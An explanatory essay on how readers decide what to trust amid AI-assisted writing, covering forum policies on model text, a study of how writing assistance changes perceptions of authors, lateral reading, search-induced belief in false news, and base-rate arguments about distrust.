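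Most texts mix claims the reader can check with claims she has to take on trust. An article on boilers may explain how pressure is lost, which she can test with her own gauge, and also mention that the author has replaced forty valves, which she can't test. Some writers divide their work along these lines. The programmer Willison (2026) himself writes everything on his blog that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I". He lets a model update his software's documentation, but he removes sentences explaining why he designed something a certain way, because the model has invented the reason. Oxide has a rule against writing with models but makes a similar exception for technical documentation. Readers of documentation expect it to be correct and don't much care who wrote it, so a model may generate the text if an employee verifies it and takes responsibility for it.

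The commenter with the Collatz example was worried about a LessWrong post that Claude, Anthropic's model, had helped to write. The post included remarks about the author's life, such as how much he had enjoyed being online without supervision as a teenager. The author had also published the draft he wrote before using the model, and it contained the same remarks word for word. A reader who couldn't tell from the style whether the remarks were his could find out by comparing the two versions.

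### Can a machine testify?

Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe something because someone said it. Richard Moran and others argue that a speaker who tells people something assures them of its truth, taking responsibility that they can hold her to. A language model can't take responsibility, so it can't give that assurance.

Ori Freiman examined this conclusion in a 2024 article on "AI-testimony". According to Freiman, theories of testimony usually exclude machines on the grounds that they have no intentions, that nobody can hold them to norms, and that people can't trust them as they trust one another. He proposes AI-testimony as a separate category, without trying to show that machines have these qualities. It covers output that states something, reaches its audience without another person's direct involvement, and seems to the audience like human speech. A chatbot's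 answer to a question fits this description. A post that someone copies from a chatbot and signs fits it less well, because a person chose to publish it and readers will take that person to be the speaker.

Jennifer Lackey's work casts doubt on another part of the argument for skipping, the idea that readers need the mental states behind the words. In her best-known example, a teacher who believes in creationism teaches evolution accurately because she knows the scientific evidence supports it. Her pupils can learn from her that humans evolved, although she doesn't believe it. If that is right, reliable statements can pass on knowledge even when the speaker doesn't believe them, and a model that was reliable on a subject could be a source of knowledge about it.

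This doesn't help someone who presents a model's text as his own. TsviBT argues that even if models turn out to have minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who posts it. A commenter compares the practice to hiring a ghostwriter, which used to cause less trouble because ghostwriters are expensive. But people can make someone else's words their own by adopting them. When a minister delivers a speech that an aide wrote, voters rightly hold the minister to every promise in it. Readers of assisted text need to know whether its author has adopted it in this way or only glanced at it before posting.

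### What it costs to judge every text on its merits

A reader who judges every text on its merits has to read at least part of every text. Suppose she has 100 texts that each take five minutes to read. Fifty look machine-written, and 5 of those are good, compared with 25 of the other 50. If she reads everything to the end, she spends 50 minutes for each good text among those that look machine-written and 10 minutes for each good text among the rest.

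Critics of skipping are right that she can stop when a text disappoints her. If she can recognise a poor text in a minute, finding and reading a good one takes her 14 minutes in the machine-looking group (nine minutes on nine poor texts, then five on the good one) and 6 minutes in the other. Skipping still saves her time, though less than if she read every text to the end. The other texts last two and a half hours in this example, so only a reader with more time than that has a reason to open the machine-looking ones.

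The time it takes to recognise a poor text therefore matters, and model prose may well increase it. Readers can spot clumsy human writing early, but moderators of the EA Forum report seeing many posts that look like good ones and turn out, on closer reading, to contain no ideas or only a few bullet points' worth. If it takes four minutes to recognise such a post as poor, a reader spends 41 minutes for each good text in the machine-looking group.

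The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If half of the machine-looking texts were good too, skipping them would gain her nothing. If she spots a model's work mainly when the writing is lazy, she will also come to believe that models always write badly. That belief may be false, but the skipping rule can still work even if many excellent texts by models pass as human, because it applies only to texts that look machine-written. It goes wrong when she extends it to texts she knows are machine-written only because the author said so. She could check whether the machine-looking texts are as poor as she assumes by occasionally reading one she would normally skip.

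### What assisted text reveals about its author

Many people who post AI-assisted text say it expresses their own views and that they have read and approved it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested how others see such writers. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons as bullet points, and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph, and the participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that models had produced some of them.

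The writers could edit the models' paragraphs but changed only 23% of them, mostly in small ways. They preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers still formed a different impression of the same people. The table shows some of the differences on scales from 0 to 100, excluding cases in which the writer had preferred the unassisted version.

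| What readers perceived | Change with a model's help |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |
| How clear it was | +9.5 |
| The writer's confidence | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion was | +4.5 |
| The writer's anger | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the assisted writers were better educated and richer, and the odds of readers thinking they were native English speakers were about four times as high. All three models shifted impressions in similar ways. The average change across the scales was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating, and still 4.8 points when it received the writer's full paragraph and was told to rewrite it.

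So assisted text seems to be a fair guide to which side its author is on, but a worse guide to how strongly she feels or how much she knows. A shift of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale won't turn an opponent of a policy into a supporter. But when a model is given only a number, it supplies every reason in the paragraph, and a reader who credits the author with those reasons is mistaken. Assistance also makes people look more alike. Writers who seemed least confident in their unassisted text gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3.

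Röttger and colleagues measure "distortion" against the impression that each writer's own paragraph gave, but that impression may also be wrong. Someone who writes haltingly may be surer of her opinion than her paragraph suggests, in which case the model's version could bring readers closer to the truth. Many of the writers evidently thought it did. The study shows that assistance changes what readers infer, but it can't show which inference was more accurate in each case.

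In a second study, the researchers warned some of 669 new writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, or told them about other effects. The warnings did not reliably change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. In a third study, the researchers had a model produce several versions and automatically picked the one likely to stay closest to the writer's stance. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but writers preferred the model's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers tend to see extreme opinions as confident and clear, so reducing the exaggeration also removed some of what the writers liked.

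Readers also trust assisted writers with more money. In an experiment, 802 people each received 20p and decided how much to pass to the author of a paragraph, who would get three times that amount and could choose how much to return. They passed 1.56p more to assisted writers than to unassisted ones. The difference was 2.49p for the paragraphs in which the model had changed impressions most, and 0.58p for those in which it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion causes the extra trust. But models changed impressions most when the original was weak, so part of the larger gap may be due to how badly those people wrote on their own.

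The study used models from 2025 and opinions with nothing at stake. People writing under their own names, for an audience whose respect they want, may check more carefully. Still, the study gives readers a reason to discount the claim "I read it and I stand by it", since people readily say this about text they have barely edited.

### LessWrong's attempt to keep writing as testimony

LessWrong has turned these arguments into rules. Its first policy, from 2025, let established users post AI-assisted text if they added significant value and vouched for everything in it. The moderators suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words. They also told people to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant and barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Gwern had earlier suggested a looser standard in *LLM acceptable use policy*, which required people to improve AI text before posting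 it unless they posted it only as a sample.

In 2026 the moderators replaced the policy. They admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban on using models, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on others. LessWrong now defines "LLM output" as text that a model wrote, even if a person revised it, or text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Authors must put such text in a block labelled with the model that produced it. They don't have to mark light editing, code, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help and put in their own words. A detector automatically rejects posts that score too high, and it now checks established users' posts too.

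The moderators credit TsviBT's essay for much of their reasoning, but their argument assumes less. It requires only that the author didn't choose the words, not that models lack minds. In their example, a reader asks an author why she is so sure of a claim. She rereads the sentence, finds that a model wrote it, and realises that she isn't sure at all. This can happen even when a model only edits the prose, since it may add a qualification or swap a word without the author noticing that the meaning has changed. One moderator gave a different reason, which is that an author who posts a text implicitly vouches that each statement in it is worth other people's attention, whether or not it is her own opinion.

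Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments below the announcement. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. As he read the rules, he would have to mark several of his most widely read posts in a way that signaled to readers to ignore them. He proposed letting authors declare instead that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", and said that even respected users got it wrong too often. Findings by Röttger and colleagues support the moderator on this point.

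The moderators still told Nanda that his posts were fine. They regarded transcribing speech as a separate case, and the detector had given all four posts he listed a score of zero. The result is sensible, but it shows how far the enforcement is from the principle. Moderators want to know whether an author means what a post says. They can't observe that, so they check whether the post sounds like a model wrote it, much as readers who say "ai;dr" do.

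The rules also concentrate on wording, but a person can write every word of a text and still pass on a model's mistakes. One commenter argued that, instead of focusing on wording, it was more important to know when an author had got the facts and arguments from a model, which authors need not disclose. One example in the discussion was a post on solar storms that moderators had chosen to recommend and whose author had used models for research. According to another user, an expert who read it called the plasma physics mostly wrong. The moderator responsible conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought its main claim was sound and the complaints about AI research were misdirected.

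The EA Forum had similar worries but leaves more to its readers. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. That failed because some people added disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort machine text with a note claiming to have edited it substantially. Since July 2026 the site has labelled posts automatically, and readers decide whether to open them.

### Before reading and after

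Much of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. A reader can use style to decide which texts to open without using it to judge the ones she has read. Before she opens a text, she knows almost nothing about it, so even a weak cue helps. Once she has followed its argument and checked each step, she has much better evidence of its quality than its style. Marking it down because it sounds like a model would override that evidence with a weaker cue.

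Two essays with the same gap in the same argument deserve the same criticism of it, whoever wrote them. But a reader may reasonably consider who wrote each essay when deciding how much the gap should make her doubt the parts she can't check herself. Oxide warns its staff that a model's research report can look well sourced yet rely on sources that another model made up. A reader who finds one such source in a machine-written article has reason to doubt the others, but she might forgive a single wrong date from a historian whose earlier work has held up.

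Some readers want contact with other people, which they can't get by judging the text alone. In the discussion of the EA Forum's policy, one user valued the forum as a meeting of minds and would want to know about a model's involvement even if the reasoning was excellent. Another thought it made no sense to draw the line at who drafted the words, because the quality of the research mattered more. Evidence can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what readers value. A reader who wants human company has a reason to skip a machine-written text, but that preference is no reason to think the text is false.

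Skipping text because of its style also changes how people write. Oxide requires that its public writing not even read as if a model wrote it, and runs every piece through a detector before publication. If the detector flags something an employee wrote unaided, which the company says is highly unlikely, the employee has to reword it. Conscientious writers will spend time avoiding phrases that were fine before 2022, while people who fill websites for advertising money can avoid the same phrases by giving the model one more instruction.

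## Check who stands behind a text

A writer can change the style of a text with one instruction to a model, but she has much less control over what other people have published about her. Some readers therefore pay little attention to the prose and check who is responsible for it. Someone with no medical training can't tell by reading an article on vaccines whether its figures are invented, but she can often find out in a minute or two who publishes the site and what others say about the publisher.

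### Critical ignoring

In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues (2023) turned this habit into general advice. They define critical ignoring as choosing what to ignore and where to direct one's limited attention. They accept the close reading that schools teach but think it comes too early, because a reader who has carefully analysed a misleading page has already given its publisher the attention he wanted. In *The attention economy has never been more cutthroat*, Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) add that people who thought critically about everything they came across would never have time to read the valuable information they found.

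They recommend three strategies:

- self-nudging: removing temptations in advance, for example by switching off notifications or setting a time limit on an app
- lateral reading: leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about its source, before reading it properly
- not feeding the trolls: refusing to argue with people who post to provoke, and blocking and reporting them instead.

Ignoring information has drawbacks. Nieman Lab's *What's the best way to deal with a flood of misinformation?* (2022) reprints a passage about an experiment in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for a month. Participants gained about an hour a day and felt slightly better, but knew a little less about political news. Kozyreva and colleagues admit that a reader has to recognise the signs of an untrustworthy source before she can know what to ignore. Of the three strategies, only lateral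 reading lets her judge whether to trust a particular text.

### One check, step by step

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, recorded a professional fact-checker as she examined an article on minimumwage.com. The article argued that if the United States raised wages to Danish levels, food would cost more and jobs would be scarcer. It linked to the New York Times, and the site looked professional. She went through these steps:

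1. She glanced at the article for six seconds and opened the "About" page, which named the site's sponsor as the Employment Policies Institute.
2. She opened the institute's own website in a new tab. It called itself a non-profit research organisation, which she found "profoundly not helpful".
3. After just over half a minute, she searched for the institute's name. She read the extracts under the search results, skipped the first four and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site about lobbying and public relations. According to the entry, a public relations firm had created the institute as one of several front groups.
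4. The entry quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence of an office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the page for the institute's name, to confirm what SourceWatch had written.
5. A little over two minutes after starting, she went back to the article and concluded that it was "advancing an agenda".

The firm was Berman and Company, which lobbies for restaurants and hotels. The fact-checker had barely read the article and still didn't know whether higher wages raise hamburger prices. But she now knew not to trust the article on things she couldn't verify, such as whether it left out conflicting research.

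Her check ended when she reached news organisations she already trusted. A reader who trusts neither the New York Times nor National Public Radio would have had to keep looking.

In an interview with Stanford, Wineburg recommends spending no more than a minute on an unfamiliar site before searching for the name of whoever is behind it. He also advises looking over all the search results before clicking on any, which he and McGrew call click restraint. Two minutes is still a long time to spend deciding whether to open a five-minute article, but the result also applies to other articles from the same source. For someone who reads twenty issues of a newsletter, a single two-minute check works out to six seconds per issue.

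### Fact-checkers, historians and students

The fact-checker was one of 45 people in the study. Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students think aloud as they used live websites. The researchers describe three tasks in detail.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500. In another task, participants evaluated minimumwage.com, and in the last they had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure in California.

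| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for judging minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average score for finding who paid for the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to identify the payer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

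Sixty per cent of the students thought the College was the more reliable group, and half the historians wouldn't choose between the two. They were impressed by the official-looking logo, the .org address, the abstract and the doctor's name, and seven of the ten historians commented on the list of references. All of these were poor signs of reliability even in 2017.

The fact-checkers were much quicker to find out who ran minimumwage.com, but they were the slowest to find out who paid for the lawsuit. Most students accepted the first name they found, often from a partisan site, while the fact-checkers chose their sources carefully and confirmed the answer elsewhere.

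The scoring somewhat favours the fact-checkers, because the top mark for minimumwage.com required naming the firm behind it, and fact-checkers find out such things for a living. Their job can't be the whole explanation, though, since two of the historians worked in much the same way and also did well. A bigger limitation is that none of the three tasks involved an honest but little-known site. The study therefore shows that lateral readers are good at rejecting bad sources, but it doesn't measure how many good ones they would also reject.

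### Can other people learn it?

Wineburg's research group tested lateral reading lessons in high schools across an urban school district. According to the group's summary, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, students who took the lessons became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content.

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of training in judging sources, with 17,120 participants. On average, training improved results by 0.42 standard deviations. Lateral reading had the largest effect, at 0.55, compared with 0.41 for lessons that taught people to ask who wrote a document, when and why. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that lateral reading is better. Results also varied so much that the effect in a new study of lateral reading could plausibly be anywhere from a moderate harm (−0.34) to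 a very large benefit (1.44).

Across all types of training, people improved more at searching (0.51) than at judging whether a source was credible (0.29), so someone can learn to search and still draw the wrong conclusion from what they find.

The true effects may be smaller than these averages. Fendt and colleagues think it unlikely that researchers left many disappointing results unpublished, and several of their tests support this. But one test estimates that only 16% of effects would be statistically significant if every result had been published, compared with about 51% in their data. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects lowers the overall average to 0.36.

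Most of these studies took place in schools and universities, but *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,666 adults representative of the German population. One group learned to check news outlets by lateral reading, and another to search for evidence about specific claims. Both became slightly better at telling reliable from unreliable information, although some of the improvements were small enough to be due to chance. Two weeks later every group had improved, including the one without training, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups.

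Lateral reading mainly reduced people's trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims increased their trust in trustworthy ones. In the filter terms above, lateral reading lowered *f*, the share of poor sources that pass, and searching raised *h*, the share of good sources that pass. A reader who worries about missing good sources may therefore need both methods.

### When searching backfires

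The strongest evidence against telling people to look things up comes from five experiments that Kevin Aslett and colleagues published in *Nature*. Participants judged whether news articles were true, and the researchers encouraged some of them to search online first. Nieman Lab's *Asking people to “do the research” on fake news stories* (2024) gives the results for the many articles that professional fact-checkers had rated false or misleading.

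| Participants | Articles | Effect of searching on belief in false articles |
|---|---|---|
| 3,006 | published in the past 48 hours | 19% more likely to rate them true |
| 4,252 | equally new, judged before and after searching | 17.6% of those who had rated them false switched to true, and 5.8% of those who had rated them true switched to false |
| 4,042 | three to six months old, judged before and after | 18% more people rated them true |
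| 1,130 | new, about COVID-19 | 20% more likely to rate them true |
| 1,677 | new, with the search results recorded | a larger increase than in the other experiments |

In the experiment with 4,252 people, searching would have done as much good as harm only if those who believed a false article had outnumbered those who doubted it by three to one. This comparison leaves out people who were undecided.

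Searching also increased belief in true articles from low-quality outlets, while the results for true articles from mainstream outlets were inconsistent. So for low-quality outlets, searching made people more likely to believe both true and false stories. That looks more like a general shift toward believing than an improvement in telling true stories from false ones.

Aslett and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. Someone who invents a story can also invent a name for it, and at first only people who repeat the story use that name. One article in the study warned of an "engineered famine". None of the participants' searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of the searches that included "engineered famine" did.

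The last experiment gives some support to this explanation. Aslett and colleagues used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites out of 100 for their journalistic practices. Searching increased belief in false articles among people who got at least 10% of their links from news sites scoring below 60. It had no such effect among people whose first ten results all scored above 85. But the researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results at random. Participants with weaker digital skills tended to get worse results, and they may also have been easier to mislead.

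Some participants pasted in the article's headline or web address. Of these searches, 77% returned at least one unreliable site among the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. But only about 9% of all searches were of this kind. If the same proportion holds for false articles, about three-quarters of the searches that returned an unreliable site used other wording, so telling people not to paste headlines would help but would leave most of the problem.

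### Does it matter how people search?

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 searches about false articles from the last experiment. People who correctly judged an article false had searched more often than those who did not (1.82 times on average, against 1.53). Their results came from better-rated sites (an average NewsGuard score of 87.3, against 82.9), and their search terms had less in common with the headline.

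Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that the problem is how people search, not searching itself. This goes further than the reanalysis supports, which compares only people who searched. People who already suspected an article may have searched more often and used more sceptical words, so their suspicion could explain both the better searches and the right answer.

Elsweiler and colleagues also had a language model write searches for the same false articles, which were by then over two years old. The results averaged NewsGuard scores of around 95, whatever instructions the model followed. The researchers suspect that search engines had since demoted or removed many of the poor pages. If so, data voids can fill up over the years, although Aslett and colleagues found little improvement after three to six months.

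Finally, they tested whether a tip could help. Each of 200 people judged one new false article, and most saw a tip next to their search results, such as to use their own words or to read all the results before searching again. None of the tips reliably improved the quality of the search results. Of those told to read all the results, 77.8% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of those given no tip, but with about 40 people in each group, that difference could be chance. People given the other three tips did slightly worse than those given none.

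Other studies found no harm from searching. In the German trial, there was no sign that either method backfired. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos less credible after an internet search than before it (an average of 1.9, down from 2.2). But they had distrusted the videos from the start, and good information on the subject was easy to find. Aslett and colleagues studied popular false stories, many of them new. Technology companies and government agencies encourage people to search in such cases, according to CSMaP's *Evaluating the Truthfulness of Fake News Through Online Searches*.

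Most participants in the *Nature* experiments had no training in lateral reading, so these findings don't refute it. Iyer (2023), in *New Research Suggests Online Search Can Increase Belief in Misinformation*, mentions that Aslett and colleagues themselves point to Civic Online Reasoning, the curriculum Wineburg's group developed. The practical lesson is to search for an outlet's name instead of the story. An outlet usually has a longer history than its latest article, so other people have had more time to write about it.

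Even a search for who runs a site can fail. One of the historians whom Wineburg and McGrew observed searched for "minimum wage.com" and got a page of results all from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added "conservative?", got another useless page, and went back to reading the site's own research. Putting the name in quotation marks and adding "funding" or "who is behind" would probably have helped.

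### When the answers are machine-written too

Lateral reading works only if the rest of the web contains independent opinions about a source. Low-quality publishers already copy one another's stories, which makes a false claim look well supported. With a language model, one person could publish fifty differently worded versions in an afternoon, before any fact-checker had seen the original. These versions would fill a data void with pages that look unrelated, though the experiments by Aslett and colleagues didn't test this.

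Search engines also increasingly answer questions themselves, with a machine-written summary above the results, and many people stop there. When the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with a summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Some of the gap may come from the kinds of questions that produce summaries, since someone who wants a single fact often doesn't need to click. But a reader who stops at the summary doesn't see which sites it relied on, so she can't practise click restraint or notice when every source has the same owner.

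In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Some 31% had serious sourcing faults, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The journalists did not test the summaries in search results, and the companies have since replaced the chatbot models, so the percentages are out of date. But sourcing errors are a particular problem for lateral reading, because the reader is trying to find out who said what.

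A model might also help readers get past a data void. It can link the phrase "engineered famine" in an article to the topic of food supplies, and search for reports that use ordinary words. The fact-checker took the SourceWatch entry as a lead and then opened the story it cited. Similarly, a reader can ask a chatbot who funds the Employment Policies Institute, but she should open at least one of the sources it names.

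### Trusting a source on some things

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in *Bounded Distrust* (2022) that readers who know which kinds of falsehood a source will and won't print can learn from it without trusting it in general. He is a liberal who doesn't trust FOX News, but he says he would believe it if it reported, with live footage, that someone had shot twenty people in Yankee Stadium. FOX may mislead its viewers in many ways, but it doesn't invent mass shootings. Checks on a source often miss this distinction because they only label the outlet reliable or unreliable.

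Bayes' theorem shows why this can work. The odds that a claim is true after a source has reported it are

odds before × *P*(source reports it | true) / *P*(source reports it | false).

The last fraction can differ enormously between claims from the same source. Suppose a partisan channel would report that a new tax had cost a city 10,000 jobs with a probability of 90% if this was true and 60% if it was false. Someone who thought the claim as likely as not should now think it 60% likely. Suppose also that the chance of a mass shooting at a given stadium today is one in 100,000. The channel would almost certainly report a real one, and the chance that it would invent one is one in ten million. After the report, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the shooting happened, although it was far less likely than the job losses to begin with. (All of these numbers are made up.)

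The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), "Would that it were that simple." He agrees with the central idea and calls it a vital life skill, but says that to use it a reader has to know the unwritten rules a source follows, what it stands to gain from lying and what would happen if it were caught. He considers this difficult and often "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to stop holding once people rely on it. For example, if viewers believe any live footage from a channel, faking some becomes more useful to anyone who wants to deceive them.

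Most people will also have to learn the unwritten rules from someone else, and they have to decide how far to trust that person before they can use the advice. A friend who assures a reader that medical experts wouldn't lie about a certain drug may be right, or may be on the experts' side.

Bounded distrust is least useful for anonymous sites. A broadcaster that faked a massacre would lose viewers and advertisers, and its reporters would lose their careers. The owner of a machine-written site under an invented author's name has little to lose, because they can abandon it and start another. Readers also have no record of the site from which to learn what it won't print. A model's mistakes follow a different pattern from a newspaper's. The model may explain a difficult idea correctly and then cite an article that doesn't exist, which few reporters would dare to do.

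### What a reputation check misses

The main drawback of checking sources is that it favours people who are already well known. Suppose a hydrologist starts a blog about flooding in her town. She knows more about the river than any journalist, but nobody has written about her yet, so a reader who searches for her name finds nothing, just as he would if a model had invented her. If most new sites are poor, it makes sense for him to move on, and if most readers do the same, she may never gain the reputation she needs.

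Readers make the opposite mistake when they keep trusting a name after the work behind it has changed. The nonprofit's old web address, which later hosted generic posts, is an extreme case. Newspapers also change owners and dismiss experienced staff, and outsiders can take years to revise their opinions.

Reputation is also a poor guide when a minority is right. The fact-checkers learned, among other things, that one of the two groups of paediatricians was large and mainstream and the other was a small splinter group. They had much better reasons than size and standing to distrust the small group, including a complaint from Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, that it had taken his words out of context. But doctors who left a professional body because it had made a real mistake would also look like a small splinter group, and most of what a reader found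 about them might come from the colleagues they had criticised.

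## Readers are already careful, and distrust is the greater danger

Several cognitive scientists argue that people already judge speakers and claims quickly and fairly well without being taught a rule, and that when they go wrong, they usually reject something true rather than believe something false. Skipping text that sounds machine-written and looking up its publisher are both meant to stop readers from believing too much. If these scientists are right, a new filter that makes readers stricter could leave them knowing less.

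### Why people are hard to fool

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against other people's errors and lies. Nobody could learn much without relying on others, but a speaker's interests rarely match a listener's exactly, and speakers sometimes gain by lying. If listeners believed everything, lying would benefit speakers so often that listening would stop being worthwhile. People still talk and listen constantly, so Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average.

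They compare this with walking down a crowded street. A pedestrian hardly thinks about trusting strangers not to bump into her, but she still watches where they are going and pays more attention when someone seems aggressive or distracted. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust.

Listeners can guard against false claims by considering whether the speaker knows the subject and means well, or by comparing the claim with what they already know. Both abilities appear early. Children notice at 16 months when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by three they prefer to learn from people who have been right before. But adults are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. Listeners therefore have to rely mostly on the speaker's track record and motives, and on whether the claim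 is plausible.

Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, developed the idea in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained that he calls the mechanisms "open vigilance" because he thinks their main function is to let people accept more of what they are told. Chimpanzees usually ignore someone who points to where something is, since they have little reason to trust one another. Humans can check what others tell them, so listening is less risky for them.

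Mercier thinks that modern readers mostly err by rejecting too much. People who refuse vaccines or believe an election was stolen have all heard the accurate account and rejected it. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that distrust came first. Someone who already believes a rumour about a vaccine has a reason to reject a doctor's leaflet, and stopping the rumour would have prevented both mistakes.

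### Believing by default

Timothy Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, also thinks people generally do well, but for a different reason. He argues that people tend to believe what others tell them, and that this serves them well because most of what they hear is honest. He measures this tendency as truth-bias, the share of messages that people judge honest, and reports that it has always been more than half in his own research.

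Let *p* be the share of messages that are true, *h* the share of true ones a listener believes, and *f* the share of false ones she believes. The share of messages she judges correctly is then

*ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

A reader who believes 80% of true messages and 60% of lies will be right 78% of the time if 95% of messages are true, 60% if half are, and 44% if a tenth are, although she is equally good at spotting lies in all three settings. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of lies in three experiments with 568 people in all. Accuracy changed linearly with that share, as this arithmetic predicts.

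Levine and Mercier disagree about whether people check what they are told. Levine's university, UAB, presents fake news and internet hoaxes as signs that people can be "astonishingly gullible", the view Mercier wrote his book against. Sperber and colleagues ask how someone who trusts by default could notice a reason for suspicion unless she was already watching for one.

They also question the best-known evidence for automatic belief. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then told them whether each was true. Participants distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. But nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, so participants had no reason to make an effort. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is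 a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

The two theories may also apply to different situations, since someone's default can be to believe a neighbour but doubt a headline. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, give reasons why a default of belief that works in conversation may not extend to the news. Trust in journalists is low around the world, populist politicians attack them, and people trust news less on social media than on news sites.

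### A little more belief in true news

If most news is true, small changes in how much of it people believe add up. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, turned this into a calculation. They simulated 1,000 people encountering news, 5% of it from unreliable sources, and assumed from earlier experiments that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of the unreliable kind. Their score for the whole population is the share of news that is reliable and accepted, minus the share that is unreliable and accepted. With *p* now standing for the share of reliable news, and *h* and *f* for the shares of each kind that people accept, this is

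*ph* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose a reader sees 1,000 items, 950 reliable and 50 unreliable. She accepts 570 of the reliable items and 15 of the unreliable ones, so her score is 570 minus 15, or 555. If she accepted none of the unreliable items, her score would rise to 570. It would rise just as much if she accepted 15 more reliable items, which means accepting 61.6% of them instead of 60%.

Acerbi and colleagues report that one percentage point is enough. The difference may arise because their simulated individuals' acceptance varied around the average but couldn't fall below zero. Some people would therefore have still believed some false news even with the average set to zero. The researchers also tested a version in which believing false news made people reject reliable news. Their conclusion held even when this effect was a hundred times as strong as the opposite one.

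The conclusion depends on how rare false news is. Raising acceptance of reliable news by *d* does more good than ending all belief in false news if *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which means that the share of false news must be below

*d* / (*d* + *f*).

The table shows how many percentage points of extra acceptance it takes to match the complete elimination of false belief.

| Share of news that is false | If readers accept 30% of it | If readers accept 60% of it |
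|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 15 |
| 30% | 12.9 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 30 | impossible |

The last column matters because the 30% figure comes from experiments with outright fake news, and Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept much more of what is merely biased or misleading. Acceptance of reliable news can rise by at most 40 points, so the conclusion fails once the false share passes 57%, or 40% if readers accept false news as readily as true news. In practice it would fail earlier. If the best possible campaign could raise acceptance of reliable news by only five points, the thresholds would be 14% and 8%.

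This comparison overstates what fighting false news can achieve, because it assumes that belief in false news could be eliminated, and nobody knows how to do that. If one campaign raised acceptance of reliable news by five percentage points and another lowered acceptance of false news by the same amount, the first would do more good as long as less than half of all news was false.

### How much of what people see is false?

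Most of the estimates that Acerbi and colleagues collected are low. Unreliable sources made up between 0.7% and 6% of the online news that Americans consumed, and about 0.1% of what people in the United Kingdom consumed. But the studies classify whole outlets as reliable or unreliable, leave out group chats and personal posts, and come mainly from rich countries.

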